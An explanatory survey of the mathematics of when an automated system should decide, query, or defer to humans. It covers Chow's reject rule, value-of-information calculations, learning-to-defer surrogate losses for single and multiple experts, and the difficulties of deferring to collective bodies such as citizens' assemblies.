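# When an AI should hand a decision to humans: models of deferral and query cost, from single experts to collective bodies

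## How a system weighs deciding against asking

An automated system defers when it hands a decision to a person or a group. On online platforms, an algorithm can filter out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and leave the rest to human moderators. A hospital could have a model read the clear chest X-rays and send the doubtful ones to a radiologist. Both examples come from *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), but engineers worked out much of the underlying arithmetic in the 1950s and 1960s, for machines that read printed characters.

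The usual models represent the human as a single expert who gives quick answers that can be checked. But some of the decisions an AI system might hand over belong to juries, citizens' assemblies or whole electorates. Whether the models also apply to these groups depends on what they assume about the expert, so this section covers those assumptions first.

A system receives a case, such as a scanned letter, an X-ray or a request to book a flight to London, and assigns a probability to each possible answer. It can then decide by itself, query a person or group, or defer to them. When it queries, it asks for information but keeps the decision, as when an agent asks a traveller about layovers and then picks the flight. Deferring hands over the decision itself, as when a moderation system sends a post to a moderator, who rules on it.

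### Chow's rule

In the oldest version of the problem, the equations do not include a human. C. K. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, studied a machine that may either name a character or reject it. Rejected characters went to "exceptional handling, such as rescan or manual inspection", and a single number represented the cost of that handling. Researchers now use the term selective prediction for this kind of set-up, in which the system answers some cases and abstains on the rest.

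Suppose an error costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing, and an abstention costs c, somewhere between 0 and 1. If the system's most probable answer has probability p, deciding has an expected cost of 1 − p, while abstaining always costs c. So the system should abstain when p is below 1 − c. If an abstention costs a tenth as much as an error, the system needs to be at least 90% sure before it decides. Chow proved in 1957 that no other rule reaches the same error rate with fewer abstentions. When a question has only two possible answers, the top probability can't fall below one half, so the system should never abstain if an abstention costs more than half as much as an error.

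*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a language model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and scoring it 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a mistake. This is Chow's rule with c = 1 − t and the points rescaled. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points, so guessing has a positive expected score only above 90% confidence. Without such an instruction, a model's threshold can be strangely low. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B tended to answer unless its confidence was below about 39%. Under Chow's rule, that threshold is right if an abstention is about 61% as bad as an error, which few people would believe of a medical question.

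All of this depends on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. A well-calibrated system is right in nine out of ten of the cases where it is 90% sure. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons why a model may go wrong. The case may be ambiguous, for instance because the inputs do not settle the answer, and then more training data will not help. Or it may be novel, unlike anything in the training data. Chow's rule handles ambiguity, since a well-calibrated system gives ambiguous cases a low top probability. The rule can fail on novel cases, because a model can be confidently wrong about a kind of case it has never met, and the rule then lets the answer through. Some designers therefore filter out unfamiliar cases before they reach the predictor, using a separate rejector (the part of the system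 that chooses between deciding and passing the case on).

### Coverage and error

Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides itself. A system that abstains on every case makes no errors but is useless, so an evaluation needs both coverage and the error rate among decided cases. Under Chow's rule, the system decides only cases whose error probability is at most c, so the error rate among those cases can't exceed c, provided the probabilities are right.

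Lowering c reduces errors but also reduces coverage, and each further error avoided requires abstaining on more cases. A case at the abstention threshold has an error probability of c, so at c = 0.05 the system must abstain on about twenty more cases to avoid one more error, and it would have answered the other nineteen correctly. Chow remarked that this matched practical experience, in which removing the last few errors takes a great deal of rejection.

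It follows that an engineer can compute the system's overall error rate from a record of how often it abstains at each threshold, without checking any answers. As c rises from zero, each newly accepted case has an error probability equal to the current c, and adding these up gives the overall error rate. This is useful where checking is expensive, but it works only if the probabilities are sound, and somebody has to establish that at some point by comparing them with known answers.

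Coverage and error can also improve together if the system gets better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested this on the language model Qwen3-14B with trivia questions. When they filtered answers by the model's own calibrated confidence, the system answered 20.2% of the questions and got 23.0% of those answers wrong. A separately trained selector, judging the same candidate answers, raised coverage to 30.9% and cut the error rate to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, the selector still beat the filter but scored worse than a system that never answers, so anyone relying on such a selector would want to test it on their own kind of case.

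### What an answer is worth

Chow's cost c is the same for every case, whoever handles the rejects. When a particular person will answer, the cost should depend on how accurate that person is. In *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) trace the literature's move from a constant cost of abstaining to one that includes the expert's mistakes. In their account, one natural choice is a penalty whenever the expert is wrong plus a fixed cost for asking.

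Decision theorists had a more general tool by the 1960s, the value of information: how much the expected result of a decision improves if an answer comes first. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, who apply it to language-model agents that put questions to their users, set it out as follows. The agent holds a belief b, which gives a probability b(θ) to each possible state of affairs θ. Each action a has a utility U(θ, a). Acting at once is worth

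V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a),

the expected utility of the best action on present beliefs. If the agent asks a question q and hears the answer y, its belief changes to b|y, and a different action may now be best. Weighting each possible answer by its probability p(y) gives

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b|y) − V(b).

The agent should ask only if the expected benefit of an answer exceeds the query cost, which includes the money and attention an answer requires and the delay it causes. An answer is worth nothing if no possible reply would change the action. Its value also depends on the stakes, not only on how unsure the agent is. In one set-up that Dong and colleagues use, a correct medical diagnosis earns ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal, so a question can be worth asking in the first task but not in the second, even if the agent is equally unsure in both.

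Suppose an AI system is 80% sure of its answer and an error costs 100. Asking an expert who is right 95% of the time costs 5. Asking a panel costs 30, and we assume in the panel's favor that it is never wrong.

| Option | Chance of error | Expected cost of error | Query cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide now | 20% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Ask the expert | 5% | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Ask a perfect panel | 0% | 0 | 30 | 30 |

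The system should ask the expert, because the answer cuts the expected cost of error from 20 to 5, a saving of 15, and the query costs only 5. The panel is not worth asking here, however accurate it is, because even a perfect answer would save only 20, which is less than the cost of the query.

Chow's rule gives the same result. Asking the expert costs 10 in all, a tenth of the cost of an error, so the system should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure. For the perfect panel, the threshold is 70%. If the system is still 80% sure but errors cost more, the perfect panel beats deciding alone once an error costs more than 150. However, the panel must also beat the expert, which it does only once an error costs more than 500.

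In this example, it makes no difference whether the system queries the expert or defers. Suppose there are two possible answers and the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the system's. If the expert agrees, the system's confidence rises from 80% to about 99%. If the expert disagrees, the system should be about 83% sure that the expert is right and switch to the expert's answer. Either way, it does what the expert recommends.

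If the expert is right only 75% of the time, a query has no value, and deferring makes the expected result worse. A contrary opinion would leave the system still 57% sure of its first answer, so asking would not change its decision. Deferring would raise the expected cost of error from 20 to 25, before counting the fee. A system that queries can ignore weak advice, but one that defers has to know beforehand how good the expert is on this kind of case, since someone who is right 95% of the time on average may do much worse on hard cases. This is one reason for learning to defer, in which researchers train the deferral rule on examples of the expert's past decisions.

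### The price of an interruption

The example assumed a fee of 5 without justifying it. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) is the standard reference for the idea that asking a question has a downside even when the person answering charges no fee. In mixed-initiative interaction, person and machine can each take or hand over the lead. Horvitz, at Microsoft Research, wanted automated assistants to weigh "the costs of potentially bothering a user needlessly", and built an email assistant called LookOut to show how.

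LookOut read each message that the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Its classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. The program then did nothing, asked the user, or drafted the appointment without asking. Asking is usually less annoying than acting when the user wants no help, but less useful when the user does want it. So asking tends to be the best choice when the probability falls between two thresholds, with doing nothing better below the lower one and acting better above the upper one.

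An example with invented utilities shows how the range of probabilities in which a program should ask narrows when the user is busy. Suppose the right choice between acting and staying quiet scores 1 and the wrong one 0, while a question scores 0.8 if the user wants the service and 0.7 if not. The program should then ask when the probability that the user wants the service is between about 27% and 78%. If the user is deep in other work and both scores for the question drop by 0.2, the range shrinks to between about 45% and 56%. If they drop by 0.3 instead, asking is never the best choice.

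Horvitz also let the query cost vary. An unwanted interruption is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on another task. Users also preferred to spend longer on long messages before accepting an offer of help, so LookOut timed its offers by message length. It withdrew an offer if the user did not respond after a while. A quarter of a century later, Dong and colleagues assign the same cost to every question, which they defend as a reasonable first approximation. It may well be reasonable for one user answering multiple-choice questions.

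### When the expert is a collective body

A system could instead ask a citizens' assembly or an electorate. Each is a collective body, a group that decides by a procedure, and differs from the expert in the example in four ways.

Asking an assembly is slow. The formula compares acting now with acting after the answer, which only makes sense if the case can wait. LookOut needed a yes or no from someone already at the keyboard, whereas an assembly has to meet, hear the question and debate it. By then, the damage may be done or the question may have changed.

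Consulting a panel also has a high query cost, because it takes many people's time and someone has to organise them. The earlier example of a perfect panel with a query cost of 30 shows how this affects the decision to ask. Asking a panel is worthwhile only when the stakes are large or the system is very uncertain, and an adviser with a lower query cost may provide most of the benefit first.

A single expert gives one answer, backed by one track record, but the members of a collective body can disagree. A body that splits 52 to 48 produces a verdict, the decision reached by its procedure, and also reveals how divided it is. A system that defers must accept the verdict, while one that queries could also use the split. To do so, it would need to estimate how much evidence a narrow majority provides and whether a different set of members would have reached the opposite verdict.

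The last and most fundamental difference is whether answers can be checked against a ground truth, a correct answer that can be established independently of the person or body asked. The expert's 95% is the share of answers that matched the ground truth. Even LookOut had a check of this sort, because the user either opened the calendar or didn't. If a town votes on whether to close a street to cars, there may be no correct answer to compare the vote with. "Right 95% of the time" then has no obvious meaning for the town, and the system's own 80% has to be a probability of something else, perhaps of how the vote would go.

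## Proofs about deferring to a single expert

The best-developed theory of deferral covers cases with one expert whose answers somebody can check. Diagnosing pneumonia from a chest X-ray is such a case. Unlike the town's vote, it has a correct answer, because the patient either has pneumonia or doesn't.

Under Chow's rule, a machine hands over the cases it is unsure about, regardless of who receives them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argued that the choice should also depend on what the recipient is good at. They imagined a model that detects melanoma but does badly on melanomas without pigment, and so passes suspected cases of that kind to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide for itself, however unsure it is. Madras and colleagues called this approach learning to defer and were the first to formalise it mathematically.

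### The best possible rule

A learning-to-defer system has a classifier h, which assigns one of K possible answers to a case x, and a rejector r, which takes the same case and outputs 0 to keep it or 1 to defer to the expert. Researchers train both on past cases, each with the correct answer y and the expert's answer m. The expert may have had information that the system lacks, such as a patient's history.

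Most of the later proofs use a loss that simply counts errors:

L(h, r) = average of 1[h(x) ≠ y] · 1[r(x) = 0] + 1[m ≠ y] · 1[r(x) = 1],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. On a kept case, the loss is 1 if the classifier is wrong. On a deferred case, it is 1 if the expert is wrong. The older problem of when to abstain is a special case, as Madras and colleagues proved: the two coincide when the expert's loss is the same on every case.

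The best rule can be worked out one case at a time. Answer i is correct with probability η_i, given everything the system can see, and the expert will be right with probability a. The system's chance of error is 1 minus the largest η_i if it picks the most likely answer itself, and 1 − a if it defers. It should therefore defer when a is at least as large as the largest η_i. If there is also a query cost c, a must exceed the largest η_i by at least c.

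Accounting for the doctor's accuracy on each case can reverse the decisions Chow's rule makes. Suppose the melanoma model has 60% confidence on a lesion without pigment, where the doctor would be right half the time, and 85% confidence on an ordinary lesion, where the doctor would be right 95% of the time. With a threshold of 80%, Chow's rule sends the pigment-free lesion to the doctor and leaves the ordinary one to the model. If asking the doctor is free, the best rule leaves the pigment-free lesion to the model and sends the ordinary one to the doctor.

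### A loss that a computer can minimise

The best rule depends on η and a, which are unknown, so the classifier and rejector have to be learned from training data. Neural network training calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. This method can't minimize L directly, because a slight change usually flips no decisions, which leaves the error count the same and gives no direction in which to move the parameters.

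Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth stand-in for the error count. Minimising the surrogate may not produce the best possible deferral rule, and a surrogate is called consistent if perfectly minimising it does. Madras and colleagues used a loss that blends the classifier's loss and the expert's according to the probability of deferring. Mozannar and Sontag proved that a version of this loss for more than two answers is not consistent. When they trained on it in an image-recognition test, the system learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so deferring always looked like the worse option.

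Mozannar and Sontag's own solution, the first consistent surrogate for problems with more than two answers, treats deferral as one more answer. The network produces K + 1 scores, one for each answer and one for "defer". The softmax function turns these into positive shares s that add up to 1, and the system chooses whichever option has the largest share. The loss on a training case is

−log(s_y) − 1[m = y] · log(s_defer).

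The negative logarithm of a share is zero when the share is 1 and grows as the share shrinks. So −log(s_y) is small when the correct answer has a large share, as in ordinary classifier training. The deferral term is small when "defer" has a large share, but it counts only if the expert got the case right. Otherwise, the system trains on the case as though there were no expert. When both terms count, a larger share for "defer" leaves less for the correct answer, because the shares have a fixed total.

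To find the minimum, consider many cases that look the same to the system. Answer i is correct in a fraction η_i of them and the expert is right in a fraction a, so the average loss is

−Σ η_i log(s_i) − a log(s_defer).

A sum of this kind is smallest when the shares are proportional to the weights in front of the logarithms. The weights add up to 1 + a, which gives s_i = η_i/(1 + a) and s_defer = a/(1 + a). For example, suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the expert is right 60% of the time:

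| Option | Weight | Share (weight ÷ 1.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.3125 |
| Answer B | 0.3 | 0.1875 |
| Answer C | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| Defer | 0.6 | 0.375 |

"Defer" has the largest share, so the system defers. The best rule also defers, since 0.6 is more than 0.5. The two always agree, because dividing every weight by the same number doesn't change their order. An engineer can add this method to an existing classifier by giving it one more output and changing the loss.

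### Estimating how good the expert is

In the table, the expert is right 60% of the time, but "defer" has a share of only 0.375. The formula p/(1 − p) converts a share p into the expert's accuracy, which here is 0.375/0.625 = 0.6. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, noticed that this formula gives an accuracy above 100% when p exceeds one half; for example, a share of 0.6 gives 150%.

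Perfect training would never produce a share above 1/2, because even an expert who is always right gets only 1/(1 + 1). In practice training is imperfect, and softmax allows any share up to 1. Verma and Nalisnick trained a system on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five kinds and 20% on the rest. For 39.4% of the test images, the system's estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 100%. Rounding those estimates down to 100% left an average calibration error of 7.58 percentage points.

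The system may still defer on the right cases, because that depends only on which share is largest. But a hospital may want to know how often its deferred cases will go wrong, and an inflated estimate of the expert's accuracy makes that rate look too low. It also overstates how high a query cost the expert is worth.

Verma and Nalisnick's fix replaces the competing shares with K + 1 separate yes-or-no questions. The first K are whether the correct answer is A, whether it is B, and so on, and the last is whether the expert will be right. The network outputs a separate probability between 0 and 1 for each question. In the worked example, perfect training would give 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, with no conversion needed. The system still picks the option with the highest number, and Verma and Nalisnick proved that this "one-vs-all" loss is also consistent. In the photograph test, it cut the calibration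 error to 3.01 points. The disadvantage is that the estimates for the K answers need not add up to 1.

*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) proves that the same problem arises, with or without softmax, for any loss of this type that treats "defer" symmetrically with the ordinary answers. This is because the answers' probabilities must add up to 1, while the expert's accuracy can be anything from 0 to 1 regardless of those probabilities. Cao and colleagues kept softmax for the answers and estimated the expert's accuracy separately, which gave a consistent loss with valid probabilities.

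### Training together or in stages

A simpler approach, called staged training, needs no special loss. An engineer first trains the classifier alone to be as accurate as possible, then trains a rejector to compare it with the expert. If the models can represent any pattern and the data are unlimited, this also leads to the best rule. With limited models, it can waste the classifier's capacity on cases that the expert will handle anyway.

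Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with a population of two groups. The expert is perfect on the larger group, and the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line. A line trained on everyone may fit neither group. Training the classifier and rejector jointly could instead fit the line to the smaller group and defer to the expert on the larger one.

In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) bounded how many more errors staged training can make than joint training. Their bounds depend on the flexibility of a family of models, measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can sort into two groups in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, this is 3. If the classifier's family has VC dimension d, there is some combination of data and expert for which staged training makes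 at least 1/(d + 1) more errors per case than joint training. This worst-case gap is at least 25 percentage points for lines in a plane, but the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points when d = 999. Charusaie and colleagues also proved that, for well-chosen families, the gap is at most the rejector's VC dimension divided by the classifier's. This upper bound is small when the classifier is much more flexible than the rejector, but if the two are equally flexible it is 1, which is uninformative because the gap can never exceed one error per case.

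Either joint or staged training can do better, depending on the data available. Joint training needs the expert's answer on every training case, and experts' time is expensive. Staged training can train the classifier on cases that have a correct answer but no expert opinion, and save the expert's answers for the rejector. Charusaie and colleagues showed that this can reduce the expert data needed when the classifier's family contains the best possible classifier. But when Mozannar and Sontag trained on only 2,000 images, all with a simulated expert's answers, their joint method reached about 70% accuracy, while a staged method, which had to train two networks on the same small set, reached about 62%.

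Much of this theory dates from when a team could easily retrain its classifier. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, focus on staged training, which holds the model fixed and learns only when to defer, because retraining a large modern model can be prohibitively expensive. Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, still favour joint training, citing experiments in which it gave better accuracy from the same amount of data. However, they study systems that choose among several trainable classifiers, whereas joint training can adapt only the machine when the alternative is a human.

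### When a perfect team exists but is hard to find

A consistent loss is guaranteed to give the best classifier and deferral rule only when it is fully minimized by a model that can represent any pattern. The guarantee is little evidence that a limited model will do well. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's simulations with linear models, their consistent loss did no better than staged training. A variant that trained the classifier only on the expert's mistakes beat staged training by 6.39 percentage points on average, though it is not consistent.

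Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, proved that learning a linear classifier and a linear rejector together is computationally hard, whatever loss is used. Even when some such pair is guaranteed to make no errors in combination with the expert, no efficient algorithm can be sure of finding a pair that does even slightly better than tossing a coin, unless NP and RP, two classes of computational problem that most computer scientists believe to be different, are the same. Without an expert, a standard method quickly finds a perfect linear classifier if one exists.

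The proof uses an expert who always answers "no" and a task where the correct answer is "yes" only for points on the right side of both of two lines. The team makes no mistakes if the rejector sends every point on the wrong side of one line to the expert, who correctly says "no", and the classifier uses the other line to sort the rest. So anyone who could quickly find a good team could also quickly find a good pair of lines, which earlier work had shown to be hard.

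This is a worst-case result, and Mozannar and colleagues offered two ways to live with it. One is an integer program, a kind of optimisation problem that commercial software can solve exactly, though only for training sets of moderate size. The other is a new surrogate,

−2 log(s_y + 1[m = y] · s_defer).

The loss adds the shares together before taking the logarithm, so it is low if either the correct answer or a justified deferral has a large share, and the two no longer compete when the expert is right. If a suitable family of models contains a perfect team, exactly minimising this loss finds one, which is not true of the softmax or one-vs-all losses. The hardness theorem implies that finding that minimum can still take impractically long. Mozannar and colleagues couldn't tell whether their loss was also consistent in the usual sense. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions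 for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proved that it is.

### Asking instead of deferring

By then, theorists had good loss functions for a system that either decides alone or hands over the whole decision. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) argued in *To Ask or Not to Ask* that such pure deferral wastes information, because whoever decides doesn't have the other's information.

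They give an example with four possible diagnoses. The patient's vital signs narrow the four to two, and the patient's spoken history narrows them to a different pair, so together they identify the diagnosis. A model given only the vital signs is right half the time, as is a doctor who hears only the history. A deferral system that chooses between the two is also right half the time, whatever rule it uses. A model that receives the history from the doctor and combines it with the vital signs is always right.

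The example depends on the doctor not seeing the vital signs. A doctor who could see them as well would be right every time, and deferral would work perfectly. So the argument is strongest where a machine can use signals that people can't easily interpret, and weaker where the human already has all the information the machine has.

Pugnana and colleagues call their method Learning to Ask. It has a standard model, which works alone, and an enriched model, which also takes the expert's input. That input might be a diagnosis, a test result, a written report or a statement of how sure the expert is. A selector decides when to ask. If the system may ask about only a fixed share of cases, the best selector picks those where the enriched model's expected loss is furthest below the standard model's. Asking for the expert's input is a query, and deferral is the special case in which the enriched model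 repeats the expert's answer.

They tested the method on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each read by at least three physicians. When the expert's input was only a verdict of healthy or not, Learning to Ask did no better than deferral. When the input was the proportion of physicians who had reported each of four conditions, accuracy was up to about 5 percentage points higher than with deferral. The largest gain came when the system consulted the expert on 90% of cases, so it would be of little use to a hospital trying to save its doctors' time. The comparison also favours Learning to Ask, because the proportions summarise several physicians' opinions while the deferral system received one simulated verdict. Still, the result is some evidence that a machine can use information about disagreement among experts, which a single verdict would hide.

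Staged training caused trouble here too, because the system came to rely on the enriched model and underused the standard one. A penalty of 0.2 errors per question during training raised accuracy by up to 16 points when the system had to decide 90% of cases alone. Joint training largely avoided the problem without a penalty. Pugnana and colleagues proved that their joint loss finds a perfect system if the chosen models contain one, but they have not proved that it is consistent in general.

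### What the theorems take for granted

All of these losses contain y, the correct answer. Without y, the system cannot check whether m = y, so it cannot learn when the expert is right. In medicine, y may itself come from a group. Mozannar and colleagues describe X-ray data in which the correct answer is the consensus of three or more radiologists and the expert is a single radiologist who took no part in that consensus. The individual is therefore judged against the panel, and a system that defers to the panel itself needs another source for y.

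The theorems also assume that the expert's chance of being right on a given kind of case stays the same between training and use. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If those were a radiologist's chances of being right on a particular scan, a model that was 77% sure should defer in the early morning but decide for itself in the late morning.

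Mou and colleagues proved that when an expert changes over time, the best rule keeps the same form but uses the expert's accuracy at the time of the decision. Their system estimates that accuracy from whether the expert's recent answers on deferred cases were right, and it beat ordinary learning to defer in tests with simulated experts. The system needs a steady supply of checked answers from the same person, which a citizens' assembly that meets once, with members chosen by lot, does not provide.

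Finally, the theorems assume a known query cost. Many set it to zero. Others add it to the penalty for the expert's errors. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), for example, gives each expert a fixed cost known in advance. Liu and colleagues say their results extend to costs that vary from case to case, provided the system knows how they vary. None of these loss functions lets the cost rise as deferred cases accumulate, although a radiologist with fifty scans waiting can't take another as easily as one with an empty queue.

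## Models of deferring to several experts who disagree

When one radiologist has fifty scans waiting, a hospital with several can send the next scan to another. The system then has to choose whom to ask as well as whether to ask, and two radiologists may read the same scan differently.

### One output per expert

The simplest extension of the single-expert model gives the network one extra output for each expert, so with K possible answers and J experts it produces K + J scores. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023) worked out the theory in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*. If expert j has probability a_j of being right on a case, the system should decide for itself when its best answer is more likely to be right than any expert's. Otherwise it should defer to the expert with the largest a_j.

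The training loss also changes very little. It becomes

−log(s_y) − Σ 1[m_j = y] · log(s_j),

where m_j is expert j's answer and s_j is the share for deferring to that expert. Every expert who got the training case right adds a term. Verma and colleagues proved that this softmax loss is consistent, and so is a one-vs-all version that asks a separate yes-or-no question about each expert.

The softmax version works less well as the pool of experts grows. In the earlier example, the likeliest answer had a probability of 0.5 and the expert was right 60% of the time. Adding nineteen exact copies of that expert cuts the best answer's share from 0.3125 to about 0.04, and each expert's share from 0.375 to about 0.05. The order stays the same, so the best decision does too, but the network has to distinguish between much smaller numbers. A mistake about one expert also distorts the estimates for the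 others, because the formula that recovers an expert's accuracy uses everyone's share.

Verma and colleagues simulated four experts, one of whom always guessed at random. As the other three improved, the softmax system's estimate of the guesser's accuracy became worse, almost in step. The one-vs-all system's estimate stayed good throughout. On skin lesions and galaxy photographs, as the researchers added better and better simulated experts, the softmax system's accuracy sometimes fell below that of a classifier with no experts.

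Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, traced part of the problem to rewarding every correct expert. Under the softmax loss, a training case shifts the network's scores in proportion to one plus the number of experts who got it right. If a hundred panel members all answer an easy case correctly, that case shifts the scores 101 times as much as it would with no experts. An engineer who modelled each member of a large assembly as a separate expert would face this problem immediately.

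*When More Experts Hurt* (2026) proposes a loss that rewards only the highest-scoring correct expert in each case. This limits the pull, but Montreuil and colleagues showed that it also lowers the score of every other expert who was right. A specialist in a rare disease is marked down on each ordinary case that both the specialist and a higher-scoring generalist get right, and may then score too low when the rare disease turns up. Montreuil and colleagues' own loss uses softmax for the answers and a separate yes-or-no estimate for each expert, so that no expert's score depends on another's. It beat the original softmax loss in all 36 matched comparisons on small pictures of clothing.

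### Perfect teams, changing rotas and tailored advice

With some single-expert losses, exact minimisation finds a perfect team whenever the chosen family of models contains one. Theorists call this property realizable consistency, and earlier losses for several experts lacked it. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) constructed a family of losses that have it. When the only cost of deferring is the expert's errors, the simplest member of the family reduces to

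1 − s_y − Σ 1[m_j = y] · s_j,

or one minus the total share on options that would have been right. The loss is zero when the whole share goes to such options, however it is divided among them. This member is also consistent in the usual sense. Montreuil and colleagues object that it depends only on the total and so does nothing to rank the experts within the acceptable set. The guarantee is also about an unusual situation, since few real teams could be perfect.

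These losses usually need a fixed pool of experts who have all answered every training case, but hospital rotas change and experts rarely have time to label them all. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the list of available experts differ from one case to the next. The system gets feedback only on the option it picks, so deferring to one doctor gives it no information about whether the others were right. It therefore sometimes has to pick at random to learn about options it would otherwise rarely choose.

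Dang and colleagues bounded the system's regret, its extra cost compared with the best rule of the same type chosen in hindsight. Under assumptions that include linear models, total regret over T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the bound on regret per case falls tenfold when the number of cases rises a thousandfold. A hospital may well see enough scans to benefit, but the guarantee is almost useless to a citizens' assembly that settles a handful of questions.

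An expert's accuracy also depends on what the expert is told. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, the system picks a person and a source of information together, before seeing what the source contains. Suppose that on a certain kind of case, doctor A errs 20% of the time without the patient's history and 18% with it, while doctor B errs 30% of the time without it and 5% with it. If obtaining the history counts as 0.05 errors, doctor B with the history has the lowest total, 0.10. A system that compared the doctors without the history would have chosen A.

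The best rule finds the lowest-cost source of advice for each expert, counting no advice as an option, then picks the expert with the lowest resulting cost. Training this rule by multiplying a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of advice is natural but can favor the wrong expert. In one example from the paper, the first expert has a cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second has a cost of 0.20 either way, so the best choice is the first expert without advice. But one version of the multiplied loss ranks experts by twice the square root of the product of their two costs. It picks the second expert, with a score of 0.40, over the first, with 0.60, because the first expert's score includes the high cost of an option that nobody would use.

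The paper's replacement estimates how often each pairing of expert and source fails when a fixed reference expert is right and when that expert is wrong. Suppose a pairing fails on 10% of the cases the reference expert gets right and 60% of the cases the reference expert gets wrong, and the reference expert is wrong on 20% of cases. The pairing's overall error rate is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. Every training case includes the reference expert's unaided answer, so cases without the paid advice still help train the system.

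### Deferring to someone new

*Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can defer to an expert whose answers were not in its training data, such as a radiologist from a neighbouring hospital who fills in for a day. The system assumes that the newcomer comes from the same population as the experts it trained on. It uses a small sample of the newcomer's past decisions, each with the case, the correct answer and the newcomer's answer. A radiologist could produce this sample by diagnosing a few old cases before a shift.

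One part of the network condenses the sample into a short numerical summary of the person. The score for deferring depends on this summary and the new case. In a refined version, past decisions count for more if they were about cases similar to the new one. To classify a picture of a car, the system relies mainly on the person's record with cars, so it may defer to someone who classifies cars well but has a poor record overall.

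Tailor and colleagues showed how modelling the average expert instead can fail. They simulated three people who were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time. A system that modelled their average applied the same rule to all three, so it deferred too often to the least accurate and too seldom to the most accurate. The system that used each person's past decisions never deferred to the least accurate, and it gave the most accurate every case in the group where the classifier did no better than chance.

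The 2024 tests used traffic signs, skin lesions and everyday photographs, again with simulated experts. Each expert always recognised certain categories (such as five kinds of traffic sign or one kind of lesion) and had a fixed chance of being right on the rest. The system received 50 past decisions from each expert for traffic signs and 140 for lesions. At test time, half of the ten experts were new to the system. Its advantage over the average-expert model was largest when the experts had different strengths, and shrank as those strengths became more similar.

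Training still required many expert answers. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, reduced the number by training a model on a few answers per expert and using it to fill in the rest. With 86 answers from each of ten simulated experts, their best systems classified 92.9% of traffic signs correctly. Accuracy was 74.8% for the classifier alone, 86.9% for the experts alone, and 90.2% for a system that modelled the average expert. The researchers deliberately chose a weak classifier so that deferral could improve accuracy.

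The method depends on good experts and clean examples. When the simulated experts could identify only two of ten kinds of object, the system with the refined summary scored 3.6 percentage points below the classifier alone, which it could have matched by never deferring. Ramgolam and colleagues also warn that inconsistent answers in the small starting set do disproportionate damage.

Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen (2026), in *L2CU*, used the recorded answers of real people to sort annotators into a few profiles by the mistakes they tend to make, such as calling horses deer. A new person labels a small set of images, and the system assigns that person to the closest profile. It then combines the person's answer on each case with its own prediction, so it queries people rather than deferring to them. For 80 new people, accuracy rose from 83.6% to 98.9%, compared with 91.8% without profiles.

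Two details weaken this evidence for profiling. The researchers generated the test answers from each person's estimated error rates, so nobody worked with the system. In their breakdown of decisions on these images, the model alone was right about 99% of the time, so the human could add little.

The bigger difficulty for a collective body is that a newly drawn assembly has no past decisions to sample. When Tailor and colleagues gave their system no past decisions, it decided nearly 99% of cases itself. They consider this a safe default for an unknown radiologist, but a system with the same default would almost never consult a new assembly.

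### Asking several experts and taking a vote

Choosing a single expert makes sense if each consultation has its own fee. If the main drawback is delay, a system can message several people at once with little extra delay. Verma and colleagues decided how many to consult using conformal inference, a family of statistical methods that use cases with known answers to set a cut-off with a guaranteed error rate.

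The system estimates each expert's chance of being right on the case. An engineer uses held-out cases to find the highest cut-off on these estimates at which the selected group leaves out the right experts no more than, say, 10% of the time. For each new case that it defers, the system asks every expert above the cut-off and takes a majority vote. The group is small when one expert stands out and larger when several look equally good.

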